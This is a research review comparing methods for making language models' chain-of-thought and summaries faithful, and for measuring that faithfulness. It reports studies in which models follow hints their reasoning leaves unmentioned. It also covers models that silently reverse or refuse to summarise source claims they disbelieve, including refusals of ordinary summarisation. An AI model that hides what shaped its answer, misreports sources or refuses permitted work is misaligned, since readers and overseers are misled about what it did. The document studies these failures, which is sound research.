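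A third experiment tested whether the effect extends to a kind of influence absent from training. After training on mathematics without hints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed wrong hints about as often with the new update as with standard RL. But when the model trained with the new update followed a wrong hint, its reasoning included the hint's value about 90% of the time, while the model trained with standard RL mentioned hints less and less as training went on. The new update also matched standard RL in accuracy without hints. In the programming task, the more transparent model was no better at repairing programs.

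### Withholding reward for reasoning after the answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, target reasoning that continues after the answer is available. They cut a chain of thought after each step and ask the model to answer immediately, as in the early-answering test. The commitment point is the first cut at which the model answers correctly, and they call everything after it "reasoning theater". They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to recognise the steps after this point.

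In ProFIL, the probe scores each response during RL through a frozen copy of the starting model. If the average score is too high, the response gets no reward, even if its answer is correct. The table compares ProFIL with standard RL at the end of training. The second column gives the share of responses that the probe flagged, except for ToolUse, where it gives the average share of planning steps.

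| Test | Flagged: standard RL → ProFIL | Accuracy: standard RL → ProFIL | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 500 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU questions) | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 500 |
| ToolUse (calls to software tools) | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | 68 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 131 |

Parekh and Goyal report that accuracy stayed the same or improved in every domain. For LiveCodeBench, this claim relies on the best score each model reached during training, which was 30% for standard RL and 37% for ProFIL. In the final test, which the paper also reports, ProFIL solved about 24 of the 131 problems and standard RL about 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain on ToolUse is only two questions.

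The method removed by far the most unnecessary reasoning on LiveCodeBench, but accuracy there ended slightly lower. Accuracy improved most on GSM8K, where the probe flagged only about three of 500 responses even after standard RL. Parekh and Goyal ran each training condition once, so the GSM8K gain may be partly luck.

The LiveCodeBench result could also reflect a real loss of accuracy. Wrong answers get no reward with or without the filter, so the filter removes reward only from correct responses. On LiveCodeBench, the third of responses with the most theater were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the third with the least. On a hard task with few correct answers, discarding some of them could slow learning.

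ProFIL does more than shorten the reasoning. A length penalty also shortened it on LiveCodeBench, but the share of flagged responses rose to 37.4%. When GPT-4.1 judged 100 responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores, it rated 73% of ProFIL's as faithful and 49% of standard RL's. But the method tests only whether the model stops once its answer is available, so the earlier reasoning could still leave out a hint or misdescribe how the model found the answer.

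### Rewarding steps that the source supports

Source faithfulness can improve accuracy more directly, because in a reading task the correct answer is in the source. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) train small reasoning models to answer questions about a passage. Their method, FaithRL, uses a separate model to check whether the passage supports each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer is correct, supported sentences earn a reward and unsupported ones a penalty. If the answer is wrong, supported sentences earn nothing extra.

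When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the researchers also cut the reasoning just before it and let the model continue from there, which gives them two versions to compare. Both versions have the same opening, so any difference in reward applies only to what follows. An additional penalty discourages the model from earning reward with sentences that add no information, such as those that repeat the passage.

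FaithRL raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average F1 score over five question-answering datasets from 44.9 to 62.3, and the share of answers that the passage supported from 66.2% to 79.8%. RL with a reward based only on the final answer raised the share of supported answers to 77.3% but lowered F1 to 38.7. This fall is surprising because the reward depends on the answer. It may partly reflect longer answers, which F1 penalises, so this baseline probably exaggerates FaithRL's advantage. In a fairer comparison, an earlier method that averages its step scores over the whole chain of thought reached an F1 of 54.2.

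Nie and colleagues also argue that unsupported steps are harmful even when the answer is correct. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps, and the small model got 59% of them wrong. But they chose the question that produced the most errors from every five candidates, so 59% is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides human labels for this kind of reward. Ten models answered questions that came with a supporting text, and annotators marked each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful to that text. The labels therefore measure source faithfulness, not reasoning faithfulness. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, so a reward for correct answers alone would reinforce about half of the flawed chains in this set. The set isn't a typical sample, because the researchers chose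 chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

Unfaithful steps and wrong answers were only weakly related across tasks. On questions that required facts from several passages, 44% to 49% of steps were unfaithful and models scored 60 to 62 on F1. On logic questions, about 30% of steps were unfaithful and models scored 69 to 71. Pham and colleagues report that adding their step labels to RL improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning, in line with FaithRL's results.

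### Which methods lose accuracy

Under some of the methods, but not all, a response can earn the faithfulness reward even if its answer is wrong. Changes in the table are in percentage points, except for FaithRL's, which are in F1 points. When one of the first three rows gives two figures, the first is for Qwen3 and the second is for Phi-4.

| Method | Faithfulness reward requires a correct answer | Change in accuracy | Compared with |
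|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for hint attribution | No | −4.9, −4.2 | Original model |
| Matching reward only | No | −3.2, −2.2 | Original model |
| Matching and correctness added | No | −1.5, −0.9 | Original model |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | No | Usually −1 to −2 | Original model |
| Reasoning-only update | No separate reward | About 0 | Standard RL |
| ProFIL | Yes | −3.1 to +5.2 | Standard RL |
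| FaithRL | Yes | +17.4 | Original model |

All four methods that rewarded faithfulness regardless of whether the answer was correct lost some accuracy. The other methods did not, except for ProFIL on LiveCodeBench, where the drop was within chance. REMUL's two-stage method fits this pattern: accuracy fell after the matching reward and recovered when the researchers trained on correct answers. This suggests that much of the measured loss comes from rewards that favour some wrong answers over correct ones, rather than from faithful reasoning itself.

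The shortcut argument explains the losses less well. It implies that losses should be largest where answers depend least on written reasoning. By the early-answering test, Qwen3's answers depended least on its reasoning on FOLIO, but the matching reward lowered accuracy there by only 0.8 points. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on BBEH, where dependence was highest. The largest loss, 5.3 points, was on the murder mysteries, where dependence was also fairly low. The results on the four test sets therefore show no clear pattern.

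Whether a method appears to reduce accuracy also depends on the baseline. REMUL improved on the original models, but it was less accurate than training with the correctness reward alone, by 1.0 points for Qwen3 and 1.6 points for Phi-4. A developer who would otherwise have trained for accuracy gives up that difference. Jia and colleagues and Parekh and Goyal used a stricter baseline, standard RL, so a difference in accuracy close to zero is more impressive in their studies than it would be in a comparison with the original model.

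The methods also differ in their models, tasks and definitions of faithfulness, so we can't conclude from the table that the form of the reward is responsible. A direct test would train Qwen3-14B again with REMUL's matching reward, but give that reward only when the speaker's answer is correct. If accuracy then matched accuracy under the correctness reward while hint attribution still rose, the losses in the original experiment would have come from the way the rewards were combined.

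## Experiments and checkpoints: faithfulness to a source against following instructions

Nie and colleagues found that training a model to stick to a passage can also make it more accurate. But people also ask assistants for speeches, advice and stories that have no source to stick to, and developers use instruction tuning to prepare models for such requests. Instruction tuning can make a model less faithful when it does have a source.

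### Training in both directions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 on instruction data and source-based data, in opposite orders. The instruction data consisted of open-ended requests and conversations, none with a source text. The source-based tasks were copying a short answer out of a passage, answering in full sentences from a passage, and summarising a news article.

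GPT-4 rated how well the models followed instructions. To measure faithfulness, the researchers checked whether answers meant to be copied from the passage appeared there word for word. For summaries and full-sentence answers, they used a separate model to estimate how strongly the source supported each sentence. They scored task performance by comparing each response with a reference answer.

LLaMA-7B, a base model, was trained first on the source-based tasks and then on instructions. The second stage raised its instruction score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell much less on copied answers. The task score for the summaries and full-sentence answers hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.32, because it measures overlap in wording. A summary can share most of its phrases with the reference and still add a claim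 that the article doesn't support, so a developer who watched only the task score would have missed the loss of faithfulness.

The prompts told the model not to include information beyond the passage. Wu and colleagues worded them this way so that following instructions and being faithful would require the same behaviour. The tuned model therefore became worse at following this instruction, even though GPT-4 rated it much better at following instructions in general.

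Its responses also became longer, which gives a model more room to add unsupported claims. To check the effect of length, the researchers measured faithfulness separately for responses no longer than the reference and for those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more among the longer responses, so length explains only part of the decline.

They also tested the opposite order by training Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, on the source-based tasks. Its instruction score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. Its answers also became much shorter, and GPT-4 may have scored them lower for that. Among responses whose length barely changed, the score fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% in the whole sample. Shorter answers might therefore account for about two fifths of the decline, although requests that suit a short answer could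 also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Mixing the data, and RESET

An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. The table shows Vicuna-7B's scores after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Faithfulness, summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Source-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
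| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The original Vicuna's score of 0.10 for copied answers makes it look less faithful than it was, because it often did not follow the requested format, and correct but paraphrased answers score zero.

Mixing recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 points of instruction following that Vicuna had lost, with almost no loss of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues call this result far from ideal, but it suggests that the two goals conflicted mainly because each training stage left one out. Replay reduces forgetting in the same way, by including earlier data in later training.

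RESET, which stands for Rejection Sampling for Continued Self-instruction Tuning, starts from the mixed model and adds a short further stage:

1. The model writes several responses to each of 8,000 training prompts, using different settings for random sampling.
2. Automatic judges score each response. The total is the task score plus twice the faithfulness score, or twice the instruction score if the prompt has no source.
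3. The model trains for one pass on the best response to each prompt, at a low learning rate.

Suppose one summary scores 0.45 for the task and 0.70 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.35 and 0.90. RESET counts faithfulness twice, so the totals are 1.85 and 2.15, and it keeps the second summary even though its wording is further from the reference. RESET-S samples twice as many responses as RESET, uses a weaker judge of instruction following, and keeps only 2,000 examples. It still did better than RESET on summaries and full-sentence answers. Its margin is probably smaller than the one in the table, because RESET's average is printed as 0.85 but its three dataset scores average 0.88.

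Ley and colleagues also selected a model's most faithful responses for training, with little success. Source faithfulness may be easier to select for because the judge can check the response against the source, while there is no record of what determined an answer to check a chain of thought against. But Wu and colleagues used the same kind of judge to choose the training examples and to grade the final model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce responses that this kind of judge scores highly, even on the three of six source-based test sets that were new to the model.

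### Why instruction data can strengthen recall

Many instruction examples come with a source text, so one might expect tuning on them to make a model rely more on what it reads. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked this reliance during the training of Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on texts that contradict familiar facts. One set contained altered biographies of 500 real people, and another described invented world events. In a third, the models were asked for altered quotations, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy".

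As Llama-2-7B trained on the Tulu instruction data, its average reliance on the text rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On invented events, its reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, its average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of these, the reading test SQuAD, uses passages that agree with the facts, so a model can do well on it by answering from memory.

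Goyal and colleagues call the pattern context-parametric inversion, because the model returns to its parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights. Like the alignment tax that Fu and colleagues measured, the inversion is a decline from a peak, and the fully tuned Llama model still relied on the text slightly more than the base model did.

The researchers ruled out several explanations, mostly by training Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction set. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely, because reliance on the source text often peaked well before the model had seen all the data once. Memorised facts don't explain the decline either, since removing the roughly 5% of examples that mentioned countries or their capitals did not prevent it on a test about capitals. Reliance also rose and then fell when the researchers kept only the examples with a source text, about 30% of the set, so a shortage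 of such examples doesn't explain the decline.

The decline in reliance on the text depended on whether the examples needed their texts. A model asked which country Lionel Messi plays for can answer without reading the attached account of his career, but it can't rank players by score without the table of scores. The researchers measured how well the model predicted each answer with the text removed, then discarded the 25% of examples it predicted best. After this, reliance on the text barely declined. The smaller dataset alone can't explain this, because cutting the data to 30% did not have the same effect.

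Their explanation is that different examples dominate the gradient as training proceeds. Early on, examples the model can't answer without the accompanying text have a high loss, so training on them teaches the model to attend to the text. Once it does, their loss falls, and examples it can answer from memory have more influence. The model can lower the loss on those further by relying on memory.

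A simplified calculation shows how the push can reverse. Let *a* be the share of attention on the text, and let the remaining share, 1 − *a*, go to the subject of the question, which brings up what the model remembers. If T is the text's support for the right answer and M is memory's support, the answer's score is

s = a × T + (1 − a) × M.

When there are only two possible answers, the model assigns the right one probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), and the example raises or lowers *a* by an amount proportional to (1 − p)(T − M). Let T be 3, and let M be 0 for an unfamiliar fact and 8 for a familiar one.

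| Attention on the text | Push from the unfamiliar fact | Push from the familiar fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.55 | −0.02 | +0.53 |
| 0.95 | +0.16 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

The total changes sign once most of the attention is on the text. The reversal is stronger if the model also memorises the unfamiliar fact during training. If M for that fact rises to 3, that fact contributes nothing to the total, which becomes −0.19.

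Goyal and colleagues' proof covers only the first two updates of a one-layer transformer, given a suitable learning rate. In a real Llama model, average attention to the text did rise and then fall, but they don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

None of their remedies worked on every kind of conflict. They expanded Alpaca by 10% with examples whose texts contradict known facts. The model then relied more on altered biographies, which resemble those examples, but no more than before on altered quotations. Its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because it had learned to distrust answers that agree with the facts. Training only the weights that direct attention helped on invented events but not on biographies or quotations. Discarding examples that could be answered without their texts kept the model relying on its texts but lowered benchmark scores.

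### An ability hidden by the chat format

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that instruction-tuned models can keep a reading ability but fail to use it in conversation. They hid one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most of the tuned models missed it more often than their base versions.

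The researchers then removed the chat template, the markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. The tuned models made fewer errors without it, in some cases fewer than the base model. They could still find the sentence when the markers were present, but the markers made them give less attention to the user's text. When the researchers increased that attention by hand, Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, about halfway to the 95.8% it reached without markers. Its score on DROP, which also tests arithmetic, fell from 46.2 to 45.8.

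Wang and colleagues also attribute the problem to examples that a model can answer without the user's text. They used attention to estimate how much each response in three popular instruction sets depended on that text. At the threshold they chose, only 10% to 23% of instructions counted as dependent on it.

Their remedy adds a special token to those instructions during training. A user can later add the same token to a question that the model should answer from the text. Compared with ordinary tuning, the token improved SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points across all nine pairings of three base models and three instruction sets. The largest gain in finding the hidden sentence was from 33.8% to 70.1%, for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

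The same model's rating on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses to general requests out of ten, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. Ratings fell in three of the nine cases and rose in six. The researchers included the token in every MT-Bench prompt, but a user could leave it out of requests that don't depend on a text.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In most later comparisons, instruction-tuned models follow a text that contradicts a memorized fact less often than their base models do, but the difference depends on how the text presents the false claim. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) inserts the claim either as a terse substitution or in a coherent passage that supports it. In all three model families, tuned models followed the terse version much less than base models did. With the coherent passage, the difference almost disappeared, and both tuned and base models followed the false claim in 88%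 to 100% of cases. This effect of phrasing suggests that tuning does not simply make models less likely to follow texts in general. Tuned models also gave neither the false answer nor the memorized one more often, so some of the change was caution rather than recall.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that most base models followed a contradictory belief in the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception; its tuned version agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more often. These studies compare base models with finished ones, so they don't show whether reliance rose and then fell during training.

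Lower reliance on the prompt can be an improvement. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered performance on one dataset by 13.5% to 31.9% for three base models, but by only 4.5% to 15.3% for their tuned versions. *Task Matters* finds that methods that increase reliance on a passage help when a task depends only on the passage, but do harm when the task also requires stored knowledge. A measure of source faithfulness therefore needs a task in which the source should determine the answer.

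On such tasks, further training can restore a model's reliance on the passage without making it worse at ordinary reading comprehension. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several methods on questions whose passages contain an altered fact. A preference-training method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of exact matches from 49.0% to 76.7%, while its SQuAD score barely changed (45.8% compared with 46.0%). The same method had no effect on Qwen3-8B.

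The paper's method removes irrelevant sentences, uses a probe to find which remaining sentences conflict with the model's knowledge, and trains the model to attend to them. It brought Llama to 91.7% and Qwen3-8B to 94.3%, and raised both models' SQuAD scores by at least seven points. Prompting was less dependable. One prompt raised Llama's result on the altered facts to 67.4%, but lowered its result on another test of conflicting passages from 53.1% to 15.1%.

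### Faithfulness that survived further tuning

Models can keep the source faithfulness they learned from some datasets after training on another. In *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness* (2023), Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues trained Flan-T5 models on FaithDial and TopiOCQA, two sets of dialogues in which a system answers from a supplied source. They added four irrelevant sources to each relevant one, so the model had to select the relevant one. They also added dialogues in which no source contained the answer and the correct response was to ask the user to clarify or rephrase.

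They then trained a model further on FaithDial alone and tested it on TopiOCQA. In the table, source precision is the share of a response's words that occur in the source.

| Training | Source precision | Similarity in meaning to the source | Overlap with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial only | 73.4 | 64.8 | 41.7 |
| Both sets | 81.2 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Both sets, then FaithDial | 79.6 | 74.2 | 55.9 |

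The extra training hardly affected either measure of faithfulness, but overlap with the reference answers fell by almost 14 points. FaithDial's responses are longer, and the model had adopted their style. Wu and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B instead kept its overlap with the references but lost faithfulness.

The second stage of training probably explains the difference. FaithDial's answers also come from a source, so training on them would not have taught the model to start answering from memory. Razumovskaia and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower in this stage. Their result shows that a model can stay faithful after a change of dataset and style, but they did not test whether it would stay faithful after training on open-ended instructions.

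The general training also raised the similarity between source and response on DoQA, a set of conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel that the models had not trained on. The score rose for all three model sizes. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 67.2 to 80.2.

### Reporting claims that a model rejects

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 940 pairs of documents to test whether models faithfully summarise claims they reject. The documents in each pair share a template that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with the models' beliefs and the other contradicts them. In an invented example, one document concludes that handwashing reduces infections and the other that it increases them.

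A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The researchers' main measure is

FaithGap = faithful share for accepted claims − faithful share for contradicted claims.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the accepted claims faithfully and 66.7% of the contradicted ones, so its FaithGap is 32.3 percentage points. The gap would be zero if a model's beliefs did not affect how faithfully it summarised claims. Gaps were close to zero on contested political and moral claims, about which models have no confident belief.

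Zahraei and colleagues used the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 to see when the gap grew. They also trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B, once on all the Tülu 3 data and once without its safety examples.

| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Researchers' run, all data | 9.7 | 21.8 |
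| Researchers' run, no safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 |

Preference training increased the gap in every row, and reinforcement learning afterwards did little to reduce it. The final Tulu-3 models had gaps of 23.2 and 31.4 points. DPO also made the failures harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the source without flagging the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

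The controlled run gives only limited support to the idea that safety training causes the problem. Removing the safety data reduced the final gap by 1.6 points out of 21.8. The removal improved faithfulness after DPO by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but slightly worsened it on factual and mathematical ones. Safety examples therefore affect faithfulness on the subjects they cover, but most of the overall gap has another cause. General training data may reward true statements over false ones, and a model could carry that preference into summaries, where it should follow the source instead.

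Leaving out safety data would be a poor remedy in any case, since it lowered the model's average on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4 and its average on capability tests from 64.3 to 59.1. Changing the preference pairs worked better. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs to prefer faithful summaries of contradicted claims and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The choice of pairs therefore matters, but they acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of DPO itself from that of its data.

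### Are better models less faithful?

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that faithfulness gets worse as models get better. Within families, the larger finished models had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, and OLMo-3's gap after DPO rose from 11.3 points at 7 billion to 24.7 at 32 billion. When the models summarised without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap.

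But size alone doesn't produce the gap. After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-3 70B had a smaller gap than Tulu-3 8B, and its gap became larger only after preference training. Some small models may also report false claims faithfully because they lack the knowledge to detect the errors. The comparison would be fairer if it used only claims that both models can identify as false.

The conclusion also applies only to documents that a model disbelieves. The evidence indicates that in several families the larger preference-trained models more often altered or withheld claims they rejected. It does not show that better models are worse at summarising in general, because nearly all the models faithfully summarised claims they accepted.

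Some of the strongest models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning first. Llama-3.1-70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap stayed at about 32 points, but only because its faithfulness rates for contradicted and accepted claims both fell sharply. With reasoning, Claude faithfully summarised 10.3% of contradicted claims and 42.4% of accepted ones, often treating the document as parody or a thought experiment. FaithGap therefore has to be read alongside the two rates it compares.

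Claude often stated in its reasoning why it departed from the source. In 96.7% of its reasoning on safety-related documents with contradicted claims, it argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. Zahraei and colleagues consider this dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible while the model fails to do the task. But the reasoning may accurately explain why the summary differs from the document, which would be reasoning faithfulness without source faithfulness. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning was typically less faithful, because it discussed structure or style and never mentioned that the model was changing the claim.

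### Corrections that the reader can see

Someone who asks for a summary of a page that recommends drinking bleach may well want a warning. Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model may add one, so they count a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful. They object when a model changes the claim without telling the reader. Their argument covers only requests to report a source, and they accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach.

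However, their measure is stricter than this argument requires. It counts refusals and partial summaries followed by the model's own correction as unfaithful, although neither hides the disagreement. On safety-related documents, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%, while Tulu-3 70B after DPO reversed it in 46.9%. The two models have almost the same overall FaithGap, but Claude's users would usually know they had not received a faithful summary, while many of Tulu's would believe the document said the opposite of what it does.

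Silent reversals may also be less common outside the test. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found two reversals in 4,592 responses. When they answered without reasoning, the models still summarised between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claim. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did, which may have made reversals less likely.

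Explicitly instructing models to be faithful improved the typical overall result by 8.8 points but made five of fifteen models worse. The instruction prohibited adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement, which could also prevent honest disagreement. Before it was added, Gemma-3 12B often reported a claim accurately and included a disclaimer. Under the instruction, the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive safety documents fell by 26.3 points. An instruction to report the claim as written and put any objection in a separate note would at least allow such disclaimers.

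## Do the measures create the trade-off? Studies that test the tests

Two models that behave very differently can have almost the same FaithGap, and tests of reasoning faithfulness can mislead in a similar way. Several of these tests check whether a model's answer changes when researchers remove its reasoning. The result depends on how much the model knows as well as how it uses its reasoning.

### A score that falls as knowledge grows

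Suppose a model reaches its final answer without reasoning on 50 of 100 questions, and on 80 after fine-tuning teaches it more facts. A test that counts an answer as unfaithful if it stays the same when the reasoning is removed gives a score of 50% before training and 20% afterwards. On the 20 questions where the model still needs its reasoning, inserting a mistake into that reasoning changes 18 answers, both before and after training. The model uses its reasoning as before where it still needs it, but a study using this test would report a 30-point loss of faithfulness. The new facts have probably raised accuracy too, so the result looks like a trade-off.

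Whether the loss of faithfulness is real depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. It may well be real under Lobo and colleagues' definition, because the reasoning probably has less influence on the 30 questions the model has learned to answer directly. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, the reasoning could describe how the model reaches its answers as accurately as before. Even a loss of influence is uncertain, because an unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need the reasoning, and the model may still have used it to reach that answer. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning can show whether it did.

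### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using the simplest version of the early-answering test, which removes all the reasoning and measures how often a model's answer stays the same. On six of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer most often, so it counted as more faithful than both smaller and larger models. Reasoning gave the smaller models little or no gain in accuracy, and the researchers suspected that these models could not yet make use of it. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier sums. A measure of what models can do without writing out their steps would show the same pattern.

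Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found that the size at which faithfulness starts to fall varies. In Pythia, faithfulness again rose with size and then fell, but it peaked at 1 billion parameters. In Llama 2, it declined with size from the smallest model (7 billion parameters) upward.

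Some of the smallest models did no better than guessing but often gave the same answer with and without reasoning. They favoured a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked for a direct answer again, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then calculated

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling.

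Here is an invented example with four options per question:

| Model | Answers unchanged by reasoning | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that favours A | 85% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Capable model | 85% | 30% | 2.8 |

The two models have the same original score. After the correction, the small model looks much more faithful than the capable one, because the small model's habit of choosing A explains its unchanged answers.

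The correction made the rise and fall in the Pythia family much shallower. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness still grew with size. Across all models and benchmarks, a linear fit on accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original measure and 74% in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using changed answers to measure faithfulness, and they dispute that a more accurate model must reason less faithfully.

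Part of the 74% may come from the correction. A model that answers correctly chooses a different letter when the right answer moves, so accurate models have a small divisor and a high normalised score. The original 2.5% is also hard to interpret. Inaccurate models that favour one letter keep their answers, as do accurate models, and a straight line can't capture a relationship that falls and then rises. The study shows that the measure mixes faithfulness with accuracy and answer habits, but not how much each contributes.

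Comparisons between languages also fit the knowledge explanation. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) correlates measured faithfulness with a language's resource level, roughly how much text and data exist in it. On knowledge questions, the average correlation was −0.49 for Aya, −0.51 for Gemma and −0.36 for Llama, so these models tended to score as more faithful in languages with fewer resources. The correlation was close to zero for Qwen. On reasoning questions, only Gemma showed a clear negative correlation (−0.31). Models can probably recall fewer facts in a language they were trained on less, so they need the written steps more.

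### Tests on models whose reasons are known

A direct way to check a measure is to apply it to a model whose reason for an answer is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such models by changing the facts they had learned. For example, in one version of a model Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A measure passes if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scores would do half the time.

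The table shows how often four tests passed for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking questions like this one and on object-counting questions.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75.2% | 41.6% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| Filler | 82.4% | 28.0% | 43.2% | 26.6% |
| Inserted mistakes | 49.3% | 40.5% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrase | 56.1% | 56.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |

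The filler test did best on Qwen's fact-checking and worst on Gemma's, where it usually scored the wrong explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but it was only slightly better than chance. On questions that needed several facts, none of the seven measures in the study was significantly better than chance. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the model's answer may shift because a cut-off or replaced explanation looks unlike normal text.

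These figures use continuous scores, which record how much the probability of the answer changes. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, early answering fell from 75.2% to 3.0% on Qwen's fact-checking questions. A yes-or-no score often gives both explanations the same result, and the researchers count a tie as a failure, so the 97% of failures includes many ties. These ties show how poorly a yes-or-no score can distinguish between explanations. Lobo and colleagues' share of unchanged answers is a score of this kind.

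The check depends on whether the edits changed the models' beliefs. They seem to have done so for fact-checking, but on a fourth task, analogies, the edited models assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one more than half the time. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations. When Qwen wrote its own, most measures did worse, partly because the explanations often left out the changed belief. A measure that can't distinguish two short explanations might still detect a larger fault, such as reasoning that repeats one sentence ten times.

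Human labels are an alternative, although people cannot see a model's internal process either. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts label reasoning from visible signs of unfaithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares measures with human labels and concludes that the measures fail to detect unfaithful reasoning when the model's answer is wrong. If so, fine-tuning that changes how many answers are wrong also changes how reliable the measures are. The same paper found that the documentation for its labelled dataset had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have mistaken unfaithful reasoning that led to wrong answers for unfaithful reasoning that led to right ones, and vice versa.

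### How far the measures agree

Faithfulness tests often give different results for the same reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models questions with hints. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that failed this test. In many settings, more than 20% of it passed the filler test, and for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint, 60% did.

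These results are compatible, because reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out the hint that shaped it. Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, and support this by sampling more responses. With a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference. However, a user normally reads only one response, and is misled if that response omits the reason for its answer.

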